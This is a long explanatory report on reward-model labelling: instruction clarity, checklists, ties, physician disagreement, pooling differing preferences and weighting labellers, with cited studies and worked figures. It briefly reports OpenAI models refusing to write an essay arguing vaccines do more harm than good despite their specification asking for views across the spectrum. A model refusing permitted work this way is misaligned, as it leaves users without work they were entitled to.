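A labelling project could test this directly without much difficulty. The textbook section recommends including some two-way questions in any survey with larger sets, for comparison. Similarly, a project could show a random share of its sets of four as pairs to other labellers, with the same instructions and hourly pay. If the outputs in a pair typically differ in value by 1 and β is about 1, detecting a 10% difference in β would take roughly 4,000 labels in each format, assuming that both formats give equally precise estimates and that the outputs' values are already known. In practice the developer would need more labels to estimate those values too, but large projects already collect many times 4,000.

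## How does a clearer task reduce labelling error?

Suppose two labellers compare two summaries of the same article. Both would give summary X 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for coverage, and summary Y 5 for accuracy and 9 for coverage. The first labeller weights accuracy at 0.7 and coverage at 0.3, so she scores X at 7.5 and Y at 6.2 and picks X. The second uses the opposite weights, scores X at 5.5 and Y at 7.8, and picks Y. If the developer instead asks which summary is more accurate and, separately, which covers more, both labellers pick X for accuracy and Y for coverage.

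Anyone who gives accuracy a weight above 5/9 picks X. If labellers' weights are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, 36% of them pick X, and two random labellers agree 54% of the time. A developer who applied the simple agreement formula to this 54% would conclude that each labeller is wrong 36% of the time, although nobody has made a mistake.

When labellers answer separate questions about each criterion, whoever combines the answers has to weigh the criteria instead. With equal weights, Y wins by 7 to 6.5. If the developer records a preference only when one summary is at least as good on every criterion, this pair produces no label. The developer could also estimate the weights from a smaller number of overall choices, but the result would again depend on an average of the labellers' own weights.

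HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI systems answer health questions, gives each criterion a fixed weight of positive or negative points, and a grader marks the criterion as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing medical benchmark, objects that people set these weights without a transparent rationale. This complaint is fair, but it applies even more to the weights in a labeller's head, which nobody can inspect.

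### Instructions and examples

The simplest way to make the two labellers agree is to tell them which criterion comes first. If accuracy always takes priority, both pick X. But a strict order would favour a summary that scores 9 for accuracy and 1 for coverage over one that scores 8 and 10, which few developers would want. Adding a threshold helps: "Choose the more accurate summary. If they are about equally accurate, choose the one with better coverage." Labellers can still disagree about what counts as "about equally accurate", but only on borderline pairs.

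*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested how much one missing phrase in an instruction affects labelling, using AmbiBench, a set of six very simple sentence-sorting tasks. Every sentence had two features that could determine its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. Participants saw one sentence labelled X and one labelled Y, and either feature could explain the labels. They then labelled a third sentence. They were right about half of the time when the instruction didn't name the relevant feature, and always right in five of the six tasks when it did.

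The one exception was when the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation. People were then right 100% of the time without being told what to look for, evidently because negation seemed obvious to them. This shared instinct helped because it matched what the researchers intended, but it would not help if the developer had something else in mind.

In another AmbiBench experiment, people had to work out the task from examples alone, labelling up to 20 sentences and seeing the correct answer after each one. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has a 50% chance of distinguishing them. An ideal learner who knew the two candidate features would therefore identify the right one within ten examples more than 99% of the time. People did much worse than this, and worse than the best language model of the time. Labellers probably need the rule in words,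 with examples to illustrate it. Real criteria such as "helpful" are much harder to explain than "contains an animal".

Longer instructions are not necessarily clearer. In one of the four labelling tasks in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), the guideline was about 4,500 characters long, and at least four of the five labellers chose the same label for 80% of items. In the task with the longest guideline, at 27,500 characters, the figure was only 45%. But that task's texts were ten times as long as those in any other task, so it may have needed the most explanation because it was the hardest.

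Detailed instructions also leave a good deal of disagreement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean speakers rated answers from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, using a rubric and an example answer that deserved a 5. Two people's ratings of the same answer still differed by two points or more 17% of the time, compared with 48% for random ratings. Nobody rated the answers without the rubric, so we don't know how much it helped.

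### Separate questions and checklists

Asking about each criterion separately saves the labeller from weighing them, and it may also make her check something she would otherwise have skipped. The best controlled evidence comes from AI raters. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, edited the instructions for two language models while the human ratings stayed the same. They then measured how similarly people and models ranked pupils' essays, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. These are the results for how well organised the essays were, on one of the essay tasks:

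| Instructions for the AI rater | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one request | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| One request per criterion | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| One request per criterion, with examples and context | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Separate questions helped both models slightly, while the examples and context helped GPT-4o but not Llama. For the overall score on the same task, cutting the examples from more than ten to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.44 to 0.39 and hardly affected Llama's. Across the study, Huynh and colleagues found that examples and context tended to raise agreement with people, while more complex rubrics lowered it. Agreement also tended to fall when they combined criteria using the cautious rule that one essay must be at least as good as the other on every criterion. These results don't directly show how people respond to the same edits.

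Another way to simplify the question is to ask whether a single output is acceptable. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), two labellers agreed 84% of the time on whether to accept an output and 72% of the time on which of two outputs was better, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Correcting for chance agreement may shrink this difference. If each labeller accepted 80% of outputs, for example, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the corrected scores would be 0.50 for acceptability and about 0.44 for comparisons.

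A checklist goes further by turning each requirement into a yes-or-no question. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote checklists for 1,147 pairs of answers. Two people independently drafted between two and ten items from the user's request, without seeing the answers, so that they couldn't tailor the checklist to a favourite. Each item covered one requirement. Some requirements were unstated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts and kept only the items that both drafts supported.

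Labelling was much more accurate with better checklists. Two other people judged 100 of the pairs, once with the expert checklists and once with checklists written by Google's Gemini model. They picked the right answer 92% of the time with the expert checklists and 61% with Gemini's. In one case, where a user asked for sexualised content about a real person, the expert checklist required a refusal, while a model-written one gave credit for including the details the user wanted.

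If the errors were random, the flip rule would imply that a developer needs about 15 times as many labels with the Gemini checklists as with the expert ones. But people who follow a bad checklist tend to make the same mistakes, so extra labels would not correct them. The gap may be smaller on ordinary data, because the researchers selected pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or otherwise misleading. They also didn't test people with no checklist.

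### What physicians disagree about

HealthBench tests separate questions on a large scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. To check the grading, physicians also judged whether responses met criteria from a shared list of 34. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements, usually two per case.

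The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, even though each question concerned only one criterion. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Answering at random at that rate would have produced disagreement in about 35% of cases, so the chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote an agreement figure of 55% to 75% from HealthBench's paper, which probably refers to a different measure that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight.

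Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Differences between the criteria explained 16%, but only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone won't raise agreement much. This doesn't quite follow, because their analysis compares the 34 criteria with one another. If all the criteria were equally vague, it would find little difference between them, but clearer wording could still help with every one.

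Missing information mattered more than medical uncertainty. Other physicians had tagged some of the conversations according to why the right response was uncertain:

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The effect is quite large for a developer, although Borgohain and Mariathas call it modest because the tags explain only about 3% of the variation. If supplying the missing context brought disagreement in the last group down to 13.2%, about 31% of all the disagreements in the table would disappear. This assumes missing context causes the disagreement, which the data can't prove. Adding context also changes what the system learns, since users often leave out important details and a good system should sometimes ask for them.

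### Asking for faults

A developer can ask labellers to mark each fault in a summary, name its type and, if possible, correct it, instead of asking which summary is better. A second labeller then checks only the marked passages, and the developer decides how much each type of fault should count. An OpenAI team proposed something similar in 2019.

Written explanations have not clearly improved reward models. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), labellers compared two responses and explained their choice. The researchers then trained one model to write such an explanation before choosing and another to give only the choice. The model that wrote explanations scored 88.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and the other scored 90.0%. Although people can write fluent reasons for choices they never made, explanations may still help a developer find unclear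 instructions.

### Allowing "about equal"

A labeller who sees no difference between two answers has to guess unless she can mark them as equal. The usual loss needs only a small change to include such labels. If d is the score of the first answer minus the score of the second, the loss for one pair is

L = −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d),

where z is 1 if the labeller prefers the first answer, 0 if she prefers the second and 0.5 if they are about equal. With z = 0.5, the loss is lowest when both answers have the same score.

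Allowing ties can reduce noise. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first answer. If every label is 0 or 1, the labels average 0.8 and have a variance of 0.16. If 60% of labellers choose the first answer and 40% mark a tie, which counts as 0.5, the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, tested this idea with simulated labels. An existing reward model supplied the preference probabilities, and the researchers trained two small models on labels with different numbers of levels. These are their RewardBench scores:

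| Labels available | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Better, same or worse | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the middle option. However, the simulation assumed that labels match the true share of preferences on average, whatever scale people use, and real labellers might choose "about equal" because it is quick. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared ways of judging aesthetic quality. Individual labellers chose ties between 0% and 26% of the time, and those who chose them more often agreed less with the group. They may have missed real differences, or their ties may only have given less information for ranking the items, which would also lower agreement.

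For this reason, Wang and colleagues made labellers pick a side unless both responses were too bad to compare. The labellers seemed to see differences that ratings had missed, since the combined label favoured one response in nearly half of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. But the researchers then discarded the 22% of pairs whose labels averaged out to roughly no preference, after collecting several forced choices on each pair to find that the responses were about equal.

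Allowing ties seems better than forbidding them, provided the developer monitors how often each labeller uses them. People don't necessarily overuse the option. Labellers in *HREF* (2024) marked ties only 4.9% of the time. Even with that option, a checklist of things to consider and two worked examples, agreement was only 67%.

Liu and colleagues also suggest defining "slightly better" to mean that 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives training a number to use, but the labeller then has to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting her own, and many people may do that badly.

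### Better screens

Changes to a labelling interface are hard to evaluate. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) asked six experienced labellers what annoyed them about their labelling interface, then redesigned it. The new version was easier to read, and clicking on a word highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries. Chance-corrected agreement on which summary was best fell from 0.59 to 0.46.

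The highlighting probably didn't cause the lower agreement with the new screen. Labellers picked the best of five summaries on the old screen, but on the new one they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked, which is harder. They had also used the old screen for six months. Agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items, so practice may have closed part of the gap. All six labellers called the highlighting useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people praise a tool when they depend on its makers for work, so developers should look at what labellers do with a new feature as well as what they say about it.

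*Tracing How Annotators Think* tracked how people read as they compared responses. They reread a response in about half of the comparisons, and they agreed more often when they did, but they rarely went back to the prompt. Keeping the prompt and both responses in view therefore seems sensible, although rereading may be a sign of a careful labeller rather than a cause of agreement. Agreement was lower when people read for longer, probably because hard comparisons take more time.

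### Pilot rounds

A developer can use disagreements in a pilot round to improve the instructions. Several people label the same small sample and briefly note their reasons. For each item they disagree on, the developer checks whether someone made a mistake, the instructions could be read in two ways, or the labellers want different things. Only ambiguous instructions need rewriting. The developer then tests the new wording, ideally with some new labellers, on fresh items, since labellers may remember what was decided about the old ones.

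The developer may not know what the instructions should say. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 spent five minutes asking people about a task, such as which email addresses a website should accept, and then predicted their decisions on new cases. Its predictions were often better than those based on instructions the participants had written, and participants said the questions raised points they had not considered. A similar interview could help a developer find gaps in the instructions before paying for a pilot.

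Published pilots seldom isolate the effect of the new wording. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) reports much higher agreement in its second round of labelling than in its first. By then the researchers had added a tutorial, personal feedback, $100 bonuses for the best quarter of labellers, and an entrance test that removed anyone who got one of its three questions wrong. Any of these changes could explain the rise in agreement.

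Disagreement between AI systems can also be a sign of unclear rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their AI systems should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that put two values in conflict, such as following instructions and being honest about uncertainty. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The researchers used the spread of these scores to measure disagreement.

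Three AI judges then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. In a random sample of requests, a majority of judges found fault with all five answers 1.1% of the time. Among requests on which the models disagreed strongly, this rate rose from 0.7% at the lower end of that range of disagreement to 9.7% at the upper end. If five quite different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy.

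When the researchers read the examples, they found that some rules conflicted, such as those to assume that users mean well and to refuse risky requests. Others were too coarse. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, the judges rated a bare refusal and a refusal with useful safety advice as equally compliant. The judges also interpreted the rules differently, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.42. For example, when a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, they disagreed about whether leaving out a theory violates a rule about factual accuracy. People who label answers by such rules face the same choices, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that conflicting or underspecified principles leave them wide discretion.

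This method identifies candidates for rewriting but doesn't prove that they are faulty. Even at the highest levels of disagreement, at least one answer passed about 90% of the time, and an answer can fail because the model ignored a clear rule. The method also misses problems on which the models agree. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

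### When people agree on the wrong thing

The main objection to all these methods is that a stricter instruction can raise agreement by making everybody apply the same poor standard. Suppose 60% of labellers read an unclear task as the developer intended and 40% read it another way. On items where the two readings give different labels, two labellers agree 52% of the time and 60% of the labels are right. A new instruction that makes everybody use the same reading raises agreement to 100%, but the labels are all right if that reading is the intended one and all wrong if it is the other. The developer therefore cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether the new instruction made the labels more accurate.

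Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran a direct test with AI judges. They split a rubric into short clauses and had five models apply each clause to a set of sample items. Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the five judges, rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, using their written reasons and, where available, examples of clear passes and failures. It never saw human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of other clauses. These are the results on SummEval, a collection of news summaries rated by experts:

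| Rubric | Agreement among AI judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Split into clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| Most disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

The first column is chance-corrected agreement and the second is a rank correlation. Rewriting the disputed clauses increased the judges' agreement with one another but not with the experts. This is probably because a disputed clause has at least two readings, and the model that rewrote it had no information about which one the experts had used.

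Rewriting the other clauses gave slightly higher agreement with the experts, but the difference could be due to chance. On two other datasets, rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. One of these was from HealthBench, where the test was weak because the edits affected only 15% of the items. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses and a small number of human labels to decide what those clauses should mean. This is good advice for human labellers too, as long as the people who settle the meaning are the ones whose judgement the reward should reflect.

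*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) is more optimistic. AI raters placed political parties on several scales, first without written definitions and then with them. One model rated Israel's Likud party at +4 for liberal democracy when it understood this to mean holding elections, and at −3 after reading a definition that included how a party uses power. The definitions also brought the raters' scores closer together, which the paper takes as evidence that the definitions weren't steering them purely arbitrarily. But an arbitrary rule can also change answers and increase agreement. Labellers who had to prefer the longer summary, for example, would agree almost perfectly.

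Agreement can rise even when the task doesn't change. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, chance-corrected agreement was 0.49 across all the labels. It rose to 0.84 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs whose labels still varied widely, and to 0.88 after they dropped pairs with no clear preference. They take the final figure as a sign of reliable data, but it mostly reflects the filtering, since keeping the most similar labels would raise agreement even if people had answered at random.

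### Whose standard should labellers apply?

In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished between prescriptive instructions, under which all labellers apply one standard, and descriptive instructions, under which they give their own views. Either kind can be clear, as in "choose the summary with fewer factual errors" (prescriptive) and "choose the summary you would rather receive" (descriptive). But if the instruction is "choose the better summary", labellers have to guess which kind the developer means.

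Prescriptive instructions suit questions whose answer should not depend on who is labelling, such as whether a response is factually accurate or follows a company's safety rules. Disagreement then points to a labeller's mistake, an unclear rule or a case the rule doesn't cover. When the reward is supposed to reflect what people want, for example in tone or level of detail, descriptive instructions are the better choice. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), about 3,600 people in five countries compared answers by their own opinion instead of an external rubric. Low agreement in such a dataset may reflect differences in people's tastes.

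In the opening example, a developer who prescribes a standard must choose the weights and defend them. A developer who asks for opinions learns that 36% of people prefer X, if the labellers resemble the system's users. Many projects need both kinds of question, and it seems best to ask them separately, with a fixed standard for accuracy and an open question about style.

### Testing whether the task still measures the right thing

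To test new instructions, a developer needs a standard that doesn't come from those instructions. In *Play Favorites*, labellers averaged 91% accuracy when judged against a more experienced team trained on the same guidelines. This is good evidence that people can learn the guidelines, but both teams would look accurate even if the guidelines described the wrong thing.

A better reference for a prescriptive task is a set of careful decisions by the people responsible for the standard, made with plenty of time and access to sources. For a descriptive task, the better reference is the choices of actual users. One group of labellers judges a sample of items with the old instructions, another group judges the same items with the new ones, and the developer checks whether the new labels match the reference more often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75%, the developer needs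 about 1,250 labels with each version. The sample should contain plenty of items like X and Y, where the criteria conflict, because labellers will choose correctly under any sensible instructions when one summary is better in every way.

It also helps to test the instructions with outputs that satisfy every line of the checklist but that no user would want, such as a summary that copies accurate sentences from the source but has no overall point. If labellers following the checklist prefer these to good summaries, the checklist is missing something important.

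The most direct test is to check whether the preferred outputs work better in use. People could read only the summary and then answer questions about the article, or decide whether the article is worth reading. This is slow, and researchers rarely do it. Gooding and colleagues cite a review in which only 3% of summarisation papers measured how well a summary served its purpose. But a developer doesn't need to test every label, because a few hundred summaries would be enough to reveal a large mismatch between what the instructions tell labellers to prefer and what readers can use.

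## How many more labels are needed when reward sources disagree?

Disagreement between reward sources can multiply the number of labels a developer needs by ten or more. In the example below, about seven labels are enough to find which of two answers one group prefers, but it takes about 92 to find which answer two groups prefer overall, mainly because the groups' preferences partly cancel out. If they cancel completely, there is no overall preference to find, however many labels the developer collects.

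### More people or more answers from each?

Suppose k labellers each rate the same answer m times, and a developer averages the ratings to estimate what people in general think of it. If the labellers are a random sample, the variance of that average is

t²/k + s²/(km),

where t² is the variance between the labellers' settled opinions and s² is the variance of the random error in a single rating. Asking the same people again shrinks only the second term. With t² and s² both equal to 1, twelve ratings from twelve people have a variance of 0.17. Twelve ratings from three people have a variance of 0.42, and twelve from one person 1.08. If that one person answered a million times, the variance would still be 1, because the developer would know her opinion very precisely and nobody else's.

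The formula leaves out any bias that all labellers share, which averaging cannot reduce.

Repeated answers are still useful for measuring t². With two-way choices, t² is half the difference between how often people repeat their own answer and how often two different people agree. If people repeat themselves 60% of the time and agree with one another 52% of the time, t² is 0.04. A developer can estimate t² from a small subset of questions, provided people don't just remember their earlier answers.

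### Two groups and one pair of answers

Those percentages fit a population made up of two equal groups. One group prefers answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and the other prefers A 40% of the time. If the developer draws labellers at random, 60% of the labels favour A. To tell a share p from an even split at the usual 95% level, the developer needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)² labels.

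| Source of the labels | Share preferring A | Variance of one label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group only | 80% | 0.16 | 7 |
| Second group only | 40% | 0.24 | 92 |
| Both groups, drawn at random | 60% | 0.24 | 92 |
| Both groups, in fixed equal numbers | 60% | 0.20 | 77 |

Switching from the first group to the random pool cuts A's lead over an even split from 30 percentage points to 10, which multiplies the number of labels needed by nine. The higher variance multiplies that number by only another 1.5.

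Taking exactly half of the labels from each group removes the variance caused by chance in who answers. That variance is t², or 0.04, and the remaining 0.20 is random error. This saves only 15 of the 92 labels, and the developer has to know which group each person belongs to.

These figures are rather low, because they give the developer only about an even chance of detecting the majority. For an 80% chance, the pool needs about twice as many labels. The formula is also crude for very small samples. With seven labels, an exact test would detect the majority only if all seven favoured A, which happens just 21% of the time in the first group.

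Asking the same few people repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. If people are drawn at random from the pool, at least 16 are needed to settle the question at this level, even if each of them answers thousands of times.

Now suppose the second group prefers A only 20% of the time. The pool is then exactly even, so more labels only make the developer more certain of a tie, but about seven labels from each group would show what that group prefers. In the original example, studying the groups separately takes 7 + 92 = 99 labels, only slightly more than the pool needs. The developer also learns that the groups favour different answers.

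### What pooled labels leave out

Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel. With β = 1, the first group's choices imply a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of A, and the second group's choices imply a gap of 0.41 in favour of B. The average favours A by 0.49, but a reward model trained on the pooled labels learns a gap of 0.41 in favour of A.

That difference is small, but in other cases pooling can change the order. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equal groups who judge summaries of different lengths:

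| Reward | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but under the softmax rule it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. Strong preferences have too little influence on the results, because tripling the reward gap from 1 to 3 raises the chance of choosing the better option only from 73% to 95%. Detecting such a narrow lead would take over 90,000 comparisons, but with enough data the reward model would reliably rank the medium summary first.

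Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. Of the four possible responses, the one that would win comparisons most often was only the second or third choice of each political group.

They prove that anonymous pooled labels cannot reveal the average reward, however many there are. The developer can recover it by having someone from every group answer each question and counting only the unanimous results. In the two-group example, both groups choose A 32% of the time and both choose B 12% of the time. The logarithm of 32/12 is 0.98, which is the sum of the two groups' reward gaps, and half of that is the correct average of 0.49. But the groups disagree on the other 56% of questions, which go unused. If ten groups were each evenly split between A and B, all ten would agree on only about one question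 in 500.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method that trains a language model directly on people's choices can use the split questions and still be sure of reaching the right answer, so this waste is unavoidable for such methods. A cheaper option is to collect two labels from each person, which shows roughly how much people differ and allows an approximate correction. Shirali and colleagues conclude that a developer has to train separate reward models to use all the data and get the average right.

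The average reward is also open to dispute. Strong preferences and consistent answering look the same in choice data, so averaging the rewards gives extra influence to people who merely answer consistently.

### One reward model or several?

Training a separate reward model for each group avoids the bias from pooling, but each model has higher variance because it has less data. In the two-group example, the pooled share of 60% is wrong by 20 points for both groups. Separate estimates are right on average, and their expected squared error matches that of the pooled estimate with only five labels in total. If the groups preferred A 62% and 58% of the time, pooling would be better until the developer had about 600 labels. With twenty groups, each about two points from the average, separate estimates would match pooling only at roughly 11,000 labels. These numbers are for a single pair of answers,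 and a reward model can also learn from similar pairs.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes two compromises. The first uses everyone's labels to learn a small set of shared features, such as accuracy or warmth, and uses each person's own labels only to learn how much weight she gives each feature. The language model Llama 7B represents an answer with 4,096 numbers, so learning separate weights on all of them for 1,000 people would mean estimating about 4.1 million values. If ten shared features are enough, the total falls to about 51,000, including ten values specific to each person.

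The second compromise groups people with similar preferences and trains one reward model per group, which helps when nobody has given enough labels for a personal model. Park and colleagues prove limits on how many labels both approaches need. The proofs assume that a shared set of features describes everyone's preferences and that people's weights on those features vary enough to reveal them all.

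If the developer needs a single system, somebody still has to combine the separate rewards, which may give labellers a reason to exaggerate. If the second group in the two-group example chose B every time, only 40% of the pooled labels would favour A, and B would win. Park and colleagues borrow a solution from auction theory, in which labellers face a cost designed to make honest answers their best strategy. This solution assumes that labellers care about the final result, which is more plausible for users who rate a product than for contractors paid by a data vendor.

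The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues rightly treats the choice of target as the central difficulty. A developer might want the average reward, a reward for one group, a personal reward for each user, or a compromise that no group finds very bad. Each target requires different data, and some may be impossible to learn from sparse and conflicting comparisons. It therefore makes sense to choose the target before buying labels, especially since a dataset without labeller identities rules out most of these targets.

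### Weighting labellers by reliability

Labellers who share the same values may still differ in how careful they are, and the developer can give the careful ones more weight. If a labeller is right with probability p, and labellers err independently, the best weight for her vote is ln(p/(1 − p)). A labeller who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one labeller of the first kind outvotes five of the second.

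It is hard to estimate p without an answer key. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate the true preference for each pair from the labels, then estimate each labeller's accuracy from how well her labels match those preferences, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing. They drop pairs whose most likely verdict is a tie, and give the remaining pairs more weight when reliable labellers agree.

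MultiPref has 227 labellers, and their average reliability score was 0.65. Guessing among the three possible labels would score 0.33. Some of the lowest scores belonged to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. The share of pairs that counted as ties rose from 12% under ordinary voting to 29%.

Huang and colleagues trained two small language models on two datasets, using three training methods, with and without their reliability estimates. The estimates raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, in all 12 comparisons, with a median gain of 2.4 percentage points. The two largest gains came where the ordinary version of one method, SimPO, had left the models worse than before training. Scores on a second benchmark rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

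Most of the benefit seems to come from deciding which pairs to keep and which answer won, not from weighting the pairs. The weights are mild, ranging from 0.5 for an evenly split pair to at most 1. In a test with one model, removing the weights lowered the win rate from 38.3% to 37.5%. Removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 35.8%, almost the same as with ordinary training.

The method assumes every pair has one true preference, which makes it risky when tastes differ. If 70% of labellers like detailed answers and 30% like short ones, the method will treat the minority as unreliable and give their labels less weight, even on questions of fact. Reliability can also depend on the topic. Liu and colleagues describe newer models in which a labeller's β varies with the type of prompt, so a nurse's labels could count for more on medical questions than on legal ones.

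### Disagreement that is not error

Weighting by reliability is also the wrong remedy if several answers are acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. One person may answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. A reward model that learns a single best answer will treat the other as a mistake.

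In one study, 20 Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 prompts about life in Malaysia. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two judges.

This is weaker evidence of a hidden consensus than it looks. The judges accepted 65% of the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The result shows that people often accept several answers, but not that they agree on which ones. Even when two answers are both acceptable, nearly everyone may prefer the same one. The judges' written reasons support the argument better, since some are based on local customs or practical concerns.

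There is other evidence that reward models do worse on such questions. For *Beyond the Binary* (2024), Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues had three people estimate how many users out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had a single correct answer, and at 0.57 when it had several.

To improve this, Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model judge each training pair ten times. If all ten judgements matched, the new loss required a larger reward gap between the answers, and if they split evenly, it required no extra gap. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 on the others. The extra judgements are cheap, but ten from one model are like ten answers from one labeller. In the variance formula, k is 1 and m is 10, so the judgements may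 be a poor measure of how much people differ.

### When two kinds of feedback conflict

Reward sources can also be different kinds of feedback from the same person. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. The standard way to combine the two pieces of evidence is to multiply them:

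P(reward | both sources) ∝ P(reward) × P(source 1 | reward) × P(source 2 | reward).

This works if the sources are independent and the developer understands how each relates to what Alice wants. But she may have asked for toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. In both cases, the developer has misunderstood one of the sources, and multiplying can produce a confident answer that neither source supports.

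Suppose one source puts the value of toast over cake at 10 and the other puts it at 0, each with a standard error of 1. If the errors follow normal distributions, multiplying the two likelihoods gives an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 0.71. The 95% range runs from 3.6 to 6.4 and excludes both original estimates. It would be just as narrow if the estimates had been 4.9 and 5.1, because its width doesn't depend on how far apart they are. Four times as much data from each source would make the problem worse, because it would halve the standard error and leave the estimate at 5.

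A developer could instead treat the two sources as a sample of possible sources, as the variance formula treats labellers. Given the gap between 0 and 10, the standard error of the average is then about 5, which is a much fairer description of what the developer knows.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues widen the estimate differently, using the behaviour that each reward leads to. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates two agents, one following each reward. It then mixes the agents' behaviour in a random proportion, such as 30% and 70%, and finds a reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with other proportions gives a range of plausible rewards.

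The range stays narrow wherever the two sources lead to the same behaviour. If both rewards make a household robot wash dishes with soap, so does every reward in the range, and the robot doesn't need to ask. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also prove that following any reward in the range is at least as good as following the worse of the two original rewards, though this guarantees little if both are bad.

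MIRD can miss the true reward when each source is right about something different, so the paper also proposes a variant that combines parts of both sources' rewards. In the paper's example, Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. She can fly for $1 in nine hours, $2 in five hours, $6 in two hours or $9 in one hour. Averaging the two rewards selects the $2 flight without showing any uncertainty. A wider estimate that allows for every compromise between cost and time leaves all four flights possible, so the assistant has reason to ask her which she prefers.

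The evidence that this works in practice is limited. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen, with five runs each. When one reward favoured cake and the other toast, the sensible plan was to make dough, which both require, and then wait for more information. MIRD and its variant were the least likely to let one reward override the other, but they sometimes did nothing.

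### When another source saves labels

A second source can also reduce uncertainty if it provides information the first one lacks. Comparisons show which of two answers is better but not whether either is good enough. Accept-or-reject labels add that information, though they can't rank two acceptable answers. Using both kinds therefore provides information that no number of labels of one kind could.

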